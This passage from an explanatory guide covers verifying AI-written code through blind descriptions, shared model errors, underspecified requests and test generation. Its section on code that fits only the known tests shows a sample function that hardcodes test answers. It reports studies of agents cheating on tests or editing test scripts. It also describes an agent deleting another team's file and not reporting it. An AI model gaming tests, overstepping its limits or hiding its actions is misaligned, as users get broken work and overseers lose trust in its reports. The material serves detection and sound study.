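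Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most. LeanScorer's result does support comparing claim by claim. It splits the problem into conditions and conclusions, rates each against the Lean statement, and rejects the whole statement if any one is seriously wrong. In one example, it rejected a statement because the conclusion had "less than or equal to" where the problem had "less than". LeanScorer doesn't use a blind description, however, so its result is not evidence about what to hide.

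### Mistakes that both sessions make

The *f* in the formula should be the false acceptance rate for mistakes the writing model actually makes. Experiments with planted bugs measure the rate for those bugs, which can be very different.

Suppose an explaining session hides 15% of planted bugs, roughly GPT-5.2's rate in the experiment by Khatib and colleagues. If right code always passes, a match raises 70% to 94%. Now suppose that a quarter of the wrong programs contain a shared error, such as the belief that Python numbers Saturday as 6, and that the explaining session repeats it every time. The false acceptance rate becomes

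0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.15 ≈ 0.36

and a match is worth only 87%. A benchmark of planted bugs would give no hint of the difference.

The figure of a quarter is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the true share for descriptions of code. Tsui's maths experiments suggest it may not be small. When models saw their own uncorrected errors presented as somebody else's, they caught at most about a tenth of them.

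Sun and colleagues acknowledge that if the code, the docstring and the annotations all miss the same edge case, none of Clover's six checks can detect it. They expected this to be rare and had not seen it in their experiments, but they made their incorrect programs by deliberately altering correct ones, so shared errors were unlikely to appear. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about keeping a description of a software project consistent with its code. They treat a successful round trip as a sign of internal consistency only, because errors in both directions can preserve the same false claim, and they call for independent checks of correctness.

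### Consistent but wrong

Min and colleagues' IdentityChain tests a model's self-consistency with a chain of programs and descriptions. A model can pass while repeating the same error throughout the chain, because the test never compares the model's programs with the request. Min and colleagues found that more accurate models were not necessarily more self-consistent, so neither property can be used to measure the other.

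*EVALOOP* (Fang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested 96 models in a longer loop. Each model wrote a program, described it, and wrote another program from the description, repeating this until a program failed the benchmark's tests. Within ten rounds, the share of tasks with a working program fell by 2.65 to 47.62 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen3-235B solved fewer tasks at first than OpenAI's o-series models but kept its programs working for more rounds.

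One of the failures would be hard for a judge to notice. OpenAI's o3-mini was asked to write a function that checks whether a list of numbers is a complete run of consecutive integers. Its first program correctly rejected lists with duplicates. By the fifth loop, o3-mini was describing the required list as "an unbroken sequence of consecutive integers" from the lowest value to the highest, and its new program accepted duplicates. Fang and colleagues regard that description as equivalent to the original task, and a judge might well agree, but the wording no longer clearly rules out a list such as 1, 2, 2, 3.

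IdentityChain compares each program with the one before it, so a model can get credit for preserving a mistake, whereas *EVALOOP* runs the benchmark's tests on every program and gives no such credit. Someone checking AI-written code usually has no ready-made tests, so repeating the loop will help them judge whether the programs are consistent, but not whether they are correct.

### Asking for several descriptions

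If one description might hide a bug, it is natural to ask for three, each from a new session. Whether this helps depends on how the person combines the answers. Suppose that each description hides a given bug with probability 0.4, independently of the others, and that the judge finds a match whenever the bug is hidden. If one match out of three is enough, the wrong program passes with probability

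1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78

If all three must match, the probability is

0.4³ ≈ 0.06

The first rule nearly doubles the false acceptances, and the second nearly eliminates them. People can follow the first rule without noticing if they get a mismatch, decide that the session must have misread the code, and ask again until a description matches.

Clover follows the first rule. Each attempt at rebuilding a docstring already produces three versions, and one match is enough. When Sun and colleagues went from one attempt to ten, the check that rebuilds the docstring from the code accepted all 60 correct programs instead of 58, but rejected 40 of the 60 programs with wrong code instead of 43. If 70% of programs are correct before the check, the chance that a matching program is correct fell slightly, from 89% to 87.5%. The drop was far smaller than it would be if the descriptions were independent, which suggests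 that GPT-4 kept making the same judgement about the same program.

Some bugs are easy to overlook every time, so descriptions by the same model are not independent, as they would have to be for the 6% figure to hold. The next table keeps the average chance that a description hides a bug at 40% and changes only how the hidden bugs are spread.

| How descriptions hide bugs | One description | Any of three matches | At least two match | All three match |
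|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every bug has a 40% chance each time | 40% | 78% | 35% | 6% |
| 30% of bugs stay hidden every time, and the rest have a 1 in 7 chance | 40% | 56% | 34% | 30% |
| 40% of bugs stay hidden every time, and the rest never do | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the middle row, demanding three matches reduces false acceptances only from 40% to 30%. In the bottom row, it achieves nothing.

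Requiring three matches also rejects more correct code. Suppose correct code matches each description nine times in ten, independently. Requiring all three matches then rejects 27% of correct code, compared with 10% when only one description is checked. Starting from 70%, one match raises the probability that the code is correct to 84%. If bugs go undetected independently in each description, three required matches raise it to 96%, while the any-of-three rule raises it to only 75%. In the middle row, three required matches raise it to only 85%, so the person would do three times the work and reject many more good programs for one extra percentage point of confidence.

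Sun and colleagues' mathematical model of a single check has the same structure. For each wrong program, they consider the meaning that the model produces most often when describing it. Let *c₀* be the chance that this usual reading fits the request although the code does not, and *u* the largest chance of producing some other particular meaning. If the model's descriptions are concentrated on its usual reading, the false acceptance rate is at most

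c₀ + (1 − c₀)u

Requiring more matches shrinks the second part but does not change *c₀*. In the middle row of the table, *c₀* = 0.3 and *u* = 1/7. Sun and colleagues assume that *c₀* is close to zero, but that assumption fails when there is a shared error.

Several descriptions are still useful for finding disagreement. If two sessions write "counts business days" and a third writes "counts every day except Sunday", the person knows to check how the code handles Saturdays. If they went with the majority instead, they would discard the third description and accept the faulty function.

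### How often different models fail together

Using a different model for the description could reduce shared errors if the two models make different mistakes. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) tested this on code by repeating a 1986 experiment. In the original, Knight and Leveson had 27 people independently write the same program, which decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict.

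Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language, covering 23 models. The 48 resulting programs that passed 200 screening tests were then run on the same million random inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 115 times, but this happened 429 times. The failures came from a small number of bugs that recurred across languages and agents, and many of them stemmed from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

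Combining programs still helped. A single program failed on 387 of the million inputs on average, while a group of three that voted on each answer failed on 131. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed on fewer than one input. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. The other 5,452, in which two of the three programs had the same bug, must have averaged about 416 failures, more than a typical program on its own.

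You can't tell whether two programs will fail together just by looking at their code. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) distinguishes how differently programs are written from whether they fail on the same inputs. The same caution applies to descriptions, since two models can explain the business-day function in quite different words and both say it skips Saturdays.

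Outside code, models also tend to be wrong together:

- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Song puts the result on one leaderboard at about 60% agreement on the wrong answer, where random choice would give a third.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.
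- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for code. A multiple-choice question offers only a few wrong answers, one of which may be tempting to every model, while a program can go wrong in many more ways. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this effect of multiple choice by comparing each pair's agreement with the level expected from the two models' error rates and from how often other models choose the same wrong answer. But some wrong answers, such as "skips weekends", are tempting in code too.

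An explanation from another company's model may be less independent than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models from the same developer agreed more on wrong answers, but the estimated difference was only 0.066 on the largest dataset and about 0.02 on two others, on a scale from 0 to 1. More accurate models also had more similar errors, so the best models from two companies may share more mistakes than two weaker ones would.

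### Whether another model describes code better

None of the experiments here tested whether an explaining session reveals more errors when it uses a different model from the one that wrote the code. The closest evidence comes from code review, where the reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as its independence.

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 review each other's programs and their own, with these effects on the final code:

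| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 |

Using a different model as the reviewer does not always give better results than having a model review its own work. Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.5 at reviewing GPT-5.5's programs, but GPT-5.5 made Claude's programs worse. These reviewers were changing the code, so they could damage it, which an explaining session cannot do. Still, a model that misjudges working code may also misdescribe it.

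Song's review experiment also supports this, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as one by GPT-5.4 and one by Claude. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was as independent of Claude as GPT-5.4 was, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

The describer and the judge may not need to be different models. Amster and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the describer, so that Gemini was both describer and judge, and macro recall changed by at most 1.1 points. But neither model had written the contracts, so the experiment did not test for errors that the writer and the describer share.

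In the earlier example, a quarter of the wrong programs contained a shared error, the session hid 15% of the other bugs, and a match raised confidence that the program was correct to 87%. A different model that repeated only half of the shared errors, and described everything else equally well, would raise that to 90%. But if it hid 30% of the other bugs, confidence would be 86%, slightly worse than with the original model. It therefore makes sense to look first for a model that reads code well, and to prefer another company's model only when the two are about equally good.

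## When the request leaves something unsaid

Even with an accurate blind description and a careful judge, the check can still pass a program that the person doesn't want. If the request left something out, the model that wrote the code had to guess, and the judge has nothing to compare the guess with.

### One request with four correct answers

The original request for the business-day function told the model to include both dates. Suppose the person had typed only: "Write a Python function that counts the business days between two dates." Suppose also that the person works in England and wants the count from Monday 21 December to Thursday 31 December 2026. Friday 25 December is Christmas Day, and Monday 28 December is a public holiday because Boxing Day falls on a Saturday. Four functions could give four different answers:

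| Last date | Public holidays | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counted | Counted | 9 |
| Left out | Counted | 8 |
| Counted | Left out | 7 |
| Left out | Left out | 6 |

All four satisfy the request, so the judge should report a match for each, although the person wants only one. Established tools also differ on whether to count the last date: Excel's `NETWORKDAYS` counts it, but `busday_count` in the Python library NumPy does not. Both count public holidays as business days unless the user lists them.

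The last date is likely to come up in a blind description, because the code has to either count it or leave it out. A line such as "includes the last date" matches nothing in the request, so the judge lists it as behaviour added by the code, and the person can say whether it is right.

Holidays are easier to miss. Most short functions ignore them, and a session that describes what the code does may not mention what it doesn't do. "Counts Monday to Friday" implies that a weekday Christmas is counted, but the reader will notice this only if they think of Christmas. They can then ask, "Would this function ever leave out a weekday?" The answer "no, never" may remind them of holidays.

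The most useful part of a blind description is often the behaviour that the person didn't ask for. It can reveal a decision the model made on the person's behalf, and only that person can say whether the decision was right. Many additions are harmless, so the ones to check first are those that could change a result, such as a rule about which dates count or what happens when a date is missing.

### How often the model guesses wrong

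In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (July 2026), Yuan, Lu and colleagues examined programs that Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote for 148 difficult Python tasks, which had complex instructions and used many different software libraries. The researchers collected about 200 bugs from each model and translated the faulty programs into English. Two experienced programmers then judged whether a reader who didn't know Python could recognise each bug from the English alone.

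They judged that a reader could see 169 of Opus's 203 bugs (83%) and 156 of DeepSeek's 191 (82%). The faulty line and a few lines around it were enough to see between 85.9% and 90.5% of these visible bugs.

Underspecified prompts caused 43.6% to 46.7% of the visible bugs, more than any other source, and therefore over a third of all bugs. The models had made plausible choices that turned out to be wrong. For example, a program might filter out records that the user expected to keep, or return a fallback value instead of reporting an error. The other visible bugs included missing steps, unnecessary steps, steps in the wrong order and wrong values, such as the 6 in the faulty business-day function. Yuan and colleagues used a separate category for prompts that omitted only conventions that people in the field would expect a programmer to know. The share would be higher if those prompts were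 counted as underspecified.

The two programmers had the tests and error messages in front of them, so they knew what had gone wrong. Someone reading the same English without them would probably find fewer bugs. The benchmark also used its tests to represent the user's intent, so some of the gaps were artificial. One task was to write a program that deletes certain files and logs their names. Its tests required a particular Python logging function that the prompt never mentioned, a detail few real users would care about.

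### Translating the code by rule

Yuan and colleagues generated their English descriptions of code mostly from fixed rules, because a model's free-form summary can lose the small deviations that a user needs to see. Their method, *verifiable literate programming*, breaks the code down into its grammatical parts, then rewrites each kind of statement using a set sentence pattern that keeps the conditions, numbers and variable names. In one of their examples, a loop that collects keywords becomes a sentence beginning "For each document in document_collection".

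Under such rules, the line that skips days in the faulty business-day function might become "if the weekday number of day is at least 6, go to the next day". A rule cannot replace that with "skips weekends", as an explaining session might. But the reworded line doesn't include the fact that 6 means Sunday, so the judge needs to get it from somewhere else.

Fixed rules work badly for some code, especially calls to library functions. For these, a model writes a short phrase based on the function's documentation, while the rules still determine the inputs, the result and the order of steps. Yuan and colleagues did not separately measure whether the translations were faithful, reasoning that the rules guarantee most of this.

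The remaining 34 Opus bugs and 35 DeepSeek bugs did not show up in the English. They typically involved Python details such as which library function to use, what its inputs mean, how to handle its result, or what side effects it has. A translation can show which function the code calls, but the reader may need to know the library to tell whether that function is right. For example, a call to NumPy's `busday_count` might be translated as "count the business days from start to end", which doesn't reveal that the count excludes the end date. An explaining session with knowledge of NumPy could do better, because it is free to mention the exclusion.

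### Showing the user the suspicious lines

A full translation of a long program is tedious to read, so the system directs the user to particular lines. It splits the prompt and the translation into small units and links each part of the prompt to the lines that seem to carry it out. A model then looks for mismatches within the linked pairs, and for units in either text that are not linked to anything.

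The system highlights each suspicious line, opens the surrounding part of the translation and displays a question. If the prompt says to combine A and B, and the code averages them, the question is whether the user meant an average. If the code does something the prompt doesn't mention, the question is whether the user wants it. The user can accept a suggested change, keep the line or write a comment. A model then revises the code, and the system translates it again. Once the user approves the translation, automated tools check for misused library functions and for inputs that break any properties the user has confirmed.

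Yuan and colleagues tested the system with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 1,140 general programming tasks and on tasks based on 30 finance papers. Pass@1, the share of tasks for which a single program passes every check, ranged from 28.7% to 73.2% before the feedback and from 65.4% to 93.5% afterwards, depending on the model and the set of tasks.

Most of the feedback came from a simulated user, a model that answered the system's questions using the task and a correct program. It could not point out bugs that the system had not asked about. Real people, without a correct program to consult, may not know what they want until they see the options, and may give wrong answers.

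Eight people, four with professional programming experience and four with little, then tried the system with GPT-5.4. They worked on eight tasks that the initial code had failed. Each person used verifiable literate programming on two tasks and other methods on the rest, so the results for the system come from only 16 attempts. Its pass rate was between the two models' pass rates with simulated users. Participants rated the system above the alternatives for finding mismatches, understanding the code and feeling confident in it. The trial suggests that the simulated results are not wildly optimistic, but it is too small to show much more.

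The questions also take time. GPT-5.4 produced about 9 per general task and 86 per finance task, and DeepSeek about 3 and 12. Between 55% and 66% of the questions led to a change in the code, and many of the others interrupted the user unnecessarily. The links between prompt and translation were useful, however, since removing them lowered GPT-5.4's pass rate on the harder general tasks from 91.9% to 72.3%.

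On the general tasks, the system also did better than ClarifyGPT, which asks about ambiguities before it writes code. Asking afterwards can bring up choices in the code that nobody had thought to ask about. It is also easier to answer "Should the last date count?" than to list in advance every decision involved in writing a business-day function.

### Editable descriptions for spreadsheet users

Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023) tried a similar idea with Codex in *What It Wants Me To Say*. They built an Excel add-in that turned a user's request into Python, ran the code and showed the result. The add-in hid the code and used program analysis to translate it into a list of English steps, which users could edit and send back as a new request.

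In one example, a journalist asks the add-in for the average mission length of each astronaut in a table. The add-in divides each astronaut's hours in space by the number of times their mission list contains "STS", the label for space shuttle missions. Some astronauts have no shuttle missions, so their cells come out empty. The journalist reads the steps, finds "count 'STS'" and changes the rule to count the commas in the list and add one.

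The empty cells prompt the journalist to read the steps, but the same rule also produces wrong numbers that are harder to spot. One astronaut spent 3,307 hours in space over two missions, only one of which has "STS" in its name. The correct average is 1,653.5 hours, but the faulty rule gives 3,307. If every astronaut in the table had flown on the shuttle at least once, there would be no empty cells, and the English steps might be the only clue to the error.

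Liu and colleagues gave 12 people this version of the add-in and another 12 a version with general advice on writing requests. People with the translated steps recovered better from failures and felt more confident and in control. When the researchers sent the translated steps back to Codex unchanged, the new code produced the same output about 85% of the time, so the steps were a fairly stable way to restate a request.

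The purpose was to teach users how to phrase requests, and this sometimes conflicted with explaining the code. Python numbers the items in a list from 0, so "position 1" in the code means the second item. The add-in added 1 to such numbers before showing them and subtracted 1 before sending them back. A blind description needs the same care, because a reader who doesn't program will take "position 1" to mean the first item.

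### How well beginners read descriptions and code

The check depends on people finding an English description easier to follow than code. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (Zi, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this from 32 university students who had taken one programming course. For each of five tasks, students read a short description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read a program meant to carry out that description and predicted the program's output for the same inputs.

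The students got all three outputs right in 59.3% of the 160 tasks when working from the description, and in 32.5% when working from the code. In 55 tasks, they understood the description but not the code. Many didn't know the Python features or library functions that the programs used. The programs came from Code Llama, an older model, but newer models also write compact Python that beginners may not have learned to read.

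English was easier, but in about 41% of tasks the student still got at least one output wrong from the description alone, even with an example. Students who had grown up without English predicted 68% of individual outputs correctly, compared with 88% for those who had grown up with only English. These descriptions were short statements of what a function should do, written by other students. A blind description with a long list of conditions and special cases may be harder to follow.

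The students also made a mistake that explaining sessions make. Half the programs were faulty, and the researchers had warned the students about bugs. Even so, 29 of the 32 students at least once predicted the same output for the code as for the description when the code returned something else. Zi and colleagues think the students assumed the code was correct and reasoned about what it was meant to do. But only three students said they had assumed the code worked as described, and some may have reused their earlier answer because they couldn't follow the code.

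A person acting as the judge could easily do the same with a vague description such as "counts business days". Every student found the input and output examples useful, but only 26 found the descriptions generally clear. So it seems sensible to ask the explaining session for both a description and a few examples, such as "for Saturday 6 June alone, it returns 1".

### Small departures that a summary leaves out

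Suppose the business-day function becomes part of a program that reads a spreadsheet of staff leave and totals the days for each employee. The program could do most of what the person wanted and still go wrong in ways that a general summary would not reveal:

| Departure | What the program does | A summary that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Silent fallback | Returns 0 if a date is missing | "Returns the number of business days" |
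| Dropped records | Skips rows with dates in an unfamiliar format | "Adds up the days for each employee" |
| Extra side effect | Sorts the original spreadsheet and saves it | "Reads the spreadsheet and sorts the rows" |
| Poor security | Pastes whatever name the user types into a database command | "Looks up an employee by name" |
| Poor speed | Reads the whole spreadsheet again for each employee | "Adds up the days for each employee" |

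A model may add a fallback to keep the program from crashing, and the person may well prefer that. But in a payroll program, a fallback value of 0 is dangerous because it looks like a real answer. Dropped records can be even harder to notice, since the totals will still look plausible if the program skips 3 rows out of 200. The suggested prompt for the description already covers missing inputs, but for this program it should also cover rows the program cannot read.

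### Code that fits only the known tests

A program can also pass all its tests without doing the job. Suppose the person gives a coding agent, a model that can edit files and run programs, two tests for the business-day function. The agent might write this:

```python
from datetime import date

def business_days(start, end):
    known = {
        (date(2026, 6, 1), date(2026, 6, 5)): 5,
        (date(2026, 6, 8), date(2026, 6, 19)): 10,
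    }
    return known.get((start, end), 0)
```

The function returns the correct answer for the two tests and 0 for every other pair of dates. This is *reward hacking*, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as "satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent". An accurate description would expose it immediately, since the function only looks up two pairs of dates and never counts anything.

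Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that models reading the code were highly effective at detecting clear cases of reward hacking. The agents in the benchmark could see and edit a test file and the script that ran it. *EvilGenie* also held back 30% of each problem's original tests, up to ten, without telling the agents, but these hidden tests improved detection only slightly. This is encouraging for the code check, but the models in the benchmark were looking for cheating, while an explaining session only describes what the code does.

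An agent could also cheat by editing the test script so that every program passes. A blind description of the function would not reveal this edit, because it is in another file. The person would see an accurate description of a faulty function alongside a report that all the tests had passed, and might trust the report.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any other agent's work. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. If several agents work on the same project, one bad solution in the shared files may therefore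 lead to more.

The rates are much lower for some models on other tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports further results from the same tests, and the table combines the two:

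| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences may be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. These scenarios test agents that can act on a computer, so the scores don't measure how often a chatbot asked for one function will return a fake solution.

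The functions discussed so far do what their code appears to do. The check depends on this, so it is unreliable for code written to mislead its reader.

### Side effects, security and speed

An agent can cause damage that leaves no trace in a program. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files used for building software. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A blind description covers what the finished code will do when it runs, but not what the agent did while working, so the person also needs a record of the agent's actions.

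User complaints suggest that doing too much is a common problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents from public posts. A model, which could give each report several labels, labelled 43.4% as overeagerness, 17.2% as destructive actions and only 1.2% as tampering with tests. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to notice and post about a deleted file than an altered test, so these shares are not estimates of how often each problem occurs.

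Side effects in the code itself are easier to find because the suggested prompt already includes a request for them. Any that the person did not request are worth asking about. For instance, the leave program may need to read the spreadsheet, but there is no obvious reason for it to overwrite the file.

Security and speed need separate questions. "Looks up an employee by name" accurately describes a program that pastes the name into a database command. But if somebody types part of a command instead of a name, the database may run it and reveal or delete other people's records. A safer program that treats the input only as a name could have the same description. The judge would find no contradiction with the request in either case, because people rarely think to specify that strangers must not be able to delete records.

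Speed can be just as hard to judge from a description. Two programs may both "add up the days for each employee", but one reads the spreadsheet once and the other reads it again for every employee. Nobody will notice the difference with five employees, but with 10,000 the second program reads the file 10,000 times. The person can ask a new session how the running time grows with the number of employees, and what a malicious user could do with each input.

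## Acting on the result and choosing further checks

When the judge finds a mismatch, the error may be in the code, the request, or the description. Models acting as judges often reject correct code, so the person should confirm a mismatch before changing anything.

### Finding out what is wrong

Running the program on the judge's example input is usually enough. For the business-day function, that input was the single day Saturday 6 June 2026, for which the request implies a result of 0 and the description implies 1.

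| The function returns | The person wants | What is wrong | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | The code | Correct the code |
| 1 | 1 | The request | Say in the request that Saturdays count |
| 0 | 0 | The description, or the judge's reading of it | Keep the code and get a new description |

The second row applies if the person's office opens on Saturdays and "business days" was a poor choice of words. In the third row, the output justifies asking for a new description. Asking again only because a mismatch is inconvenient would let more wrong code through.

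After changing one thing, the person runs the same input again and repeats the whole check, because a correction can introduce a new fault. The repeat uses another new session because the old one has already described the previous version of the code. The input is worth keeping as a permanent test.

The person can correct the code by giving the session that wrote it the input and the right answer. In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic recommends clearing the conversation after two failed corrections and starting again with a more specific prompt, because failed attempts clutter the context.

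### Correcting the request instead of the code

If the model misread the request, correcting one line may leave the same misreading elsewhere in the program. Tian and Chen (2026), in *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation*, describe a system called Specine that changes the request instead. It treats the code as evidence of how the model read the request, and works like this:

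1. A model writes a program from the request.
2. The model separately writes tests from the request, without seeing the program. If the program passes these tests and any examples that came with the request, Specine accepts it and stops.
3. If the program fails, the model describes it from the code alone, under seven headings such as inputs, outputs and functional requirements.
4. The model compares this description with the request and adds to the request. It chooses from ten kinds of addition, including a statement of purpose, definitions of key terms and worked examples.
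5. The model writes a new program from the longer request. Specine keeps the addition if the new program passes more tests, and makes up to ten attempts.

The third step produces a blind description, but Specine uses it to diagnose a failure that the tests have already found, so it does not describe a wrong program that passes the tests.

Tian and Chen tested Specine on competition problems with four models from 2024. On one set, GPT-4o mini solved 33.7% from the plain request and 56.3% with Specine, compared with 49.0% for the best of ten other methods. Specine's score fell to 52.0% when they replaced the description with the error messages from failed tests, and to 42.7% when they kept the description but removed the list of ten additions to the request. The description helped, but the list helped more. The most useful addition was worked examples with explanations, followed by a clearer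 purpose and clearer output requirements.

Only 60% to 73% of Specine's tests were consistent with a correct program, depending on the model and the problems. Tian and Chen examined 60 of Specine's failures and traced 23 to poor tests, 25 to poor additions to the request and 12 to inaccurate descriptions.

Specine also treats every failed test as a misreading, although a model can read a request correctly and still make a mistake in the code. *BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to separate the two. It breaks the request into numbered clauses and predicts how a correct program should behave. It then writes up to 20 programs and runs them on inputs whose correct outputs nobody has worked out. If a program breaks a prediction, the system first checks whether the request really requires that behaviour. If examples and agreement between programs don't settle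 this, a model decides from the original request and the two competing behaviours, without seeing any code. The system changes the request only if it concludes that the wording caused the problem.

In one example, a player may delete the number at position *i* of a sequence if it is not divisible by *i* + 1, and the program must determine whether the player can delete the whole sequence. For the sequence 1, 3, the player can delete the 1. If the 3 then moves up to position 1, the player can delete it too, because 3 is not divisible by 2. If it stays at position 2, the player is stuck, because 3 is divisible by 3. The request doesn't specify which rule applies, and some programs output yes while others output no. BeSpec adds a clause saying that the remaining numbers move up.

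The next table gives the average share of problems solved across six test settings and the average number of tokens per problem (tokens are the word fragments that models process).

| Model | Plain request | Specine | BeSpec | Tokens, Specine | Tokens, BeSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.2% | 35.6% | 44.0% | 25,400 | 60,300 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.3% | 34.8% | 41.3% | 61,900 | 122,100 |
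| GPT-5 mini | 50.7% | 63.4% | 70.6% | 33,500 | 104,700 |

BeSpec solved more problems than Specine but used two to three times as many tokens. The comparison may be a little unfair to Specine, because Xu and colleagues allowed it three attempts, while Tian and Chen allowed ten and found that it kept improving. Some of BeSpec's advantage comes from having 20 programs to choose from. On a smaller sample, GPT-5 mini did only 4.7% worse with the original request and a simple majority vote to choose the program.

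Changing a request automatically is risky. In 120 runs that Xu and colleagues audited, BeSpec improved the request in 55 and made it worse in 12, usually by adding a false rule or removing a correct one. Anyone who lets a model reword a request should therefore read the new version. In 10 of the runs, all the programs shared the same misreading, so comparing them didn't reveal it. In all 10, an example supplied with the problem exposed the error. Adding a line such as "Monday 1 June to Sunday 7 June 2026 should give 5" to the request takes little effort and guards against the same failure.

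### Writing tests after a match

After a match, the natural next step is to run the program on inputs with known answers. A third session can write these tests from the request, the person's definitions and the function's name and inputs. It should not see the code or the blind description. For the business-day function, it might write:

```python
from datetime import date

assert business_days(date(2026, 6, 1), date(2026, 6, 7)) == 5
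assert business_days(date(2026, 6, 6), date(2026, 6, 6)) == 0
assert business_days(date(2026, 6, 1), date(2026, 6, 1)) == 1
```

The faulty function returns 6, 1 and 1, so it fails the first two tests.

How well such tests work depends on how much the test writer knows about what the person wants. Haeri and Ghelichi (2026), in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 write short Python functions from brief requests that left out some rules, such as what to do with invalid inputs. Of the 48 functions, 30 were wrong. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without using the code, under several conditions:

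| What the test writer received | Wrong functions caught |
|---|---|
| The request | 0 of 30 |
| The request, with twice as many tests | 3 of 30 |
| The request and an instruction to plan the tests first | 2 of 30 |
| The request and an instruction to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 of 30 |
| The full rules in a paragraph | 27 of 30 |
| The full rules as a list, with one test per rule | 30 of 30 |

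The rules helped the tests catch wrong functions, while writing more tests helped little. When Haeri and Ghelichi removed the rules about invalid inputs from the list, the tests caught only 6 of the 30 wrong functions. But the test writer knew rules that the code writer had never seen, so the experiment mostly shows the value of writing down what a request leaves out. Someone who can list those rules could also include them in the request.

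The rules also prevented false alarms. On three trickier tasks, a test writer with only the request and the advice about edge cases rejected correct code in 33% of checks, because it guessed what should happen in unusual cases. With the rules, it never rejected correct code. A test based on a rule can still miss a bug if it uses the wrong input. One rule required a size of at least 1. The test tried 0, which the function handled correctly, so nobody noticed that −1 did not work.

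The models made no mistakes in 45 valid attempts at eight tasks where the difficulty lay in the algorithm, so the experiment does not show how well such tests find errors in difficult logic.

If a test fails, the person should work out the right answer from the request before letting a model change anything. Haeri and Ghelichi also tried a system that corrected code and tests together, and found that it could rewrite a correct test to fit faulty code.

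### When the test writer sees the faulty code

Like the agents in *SpecGuardBench*, a test writer that sees a faulty program may copy its mistakes into the tests. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a Java method that should treat two pieces of text as equal if their contents are the same. A faulty version also required both to be the same type of object. A model that saw this version wrote a test requiring the wrong answer, while a model that saw the correct version wrote a test requiring the right one.

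Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens, using 11 models and 318 methods from real Java projects, each in a faulty and a corrected version. When the models were given the faulty version, 3.84% of their tests passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code, compared with 0.46% when they were given the correct version. The share of tests that exposed the bug was also lower with the faulty version, at 2.98% compared with 8.51%. Models that wrote more useful tests from correct code also tended to write more misleading ones from faulty code, so a stronger model may not solve the problem.

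Zhao and colleagues then had the models describe the faulty method and write tests from the description alone. On average, these tests exposed the bug in 73 methods, up from 45 when the models saw the code. Adding the description without removing the code left the share of misleading tests almost unchanged, at 3.80%.

This result doesn't justify writing tests from a blind description. Zhao and colleagues asked models for the method's intention and warned them that the code might have bugs, so the models could correct errors as they wrote. A blind description should keep the errors. If a function counts Saturdays by mistake, the description should say it "counts Monday to Saturday", and tests based on that description would require the function to count Saturdays.

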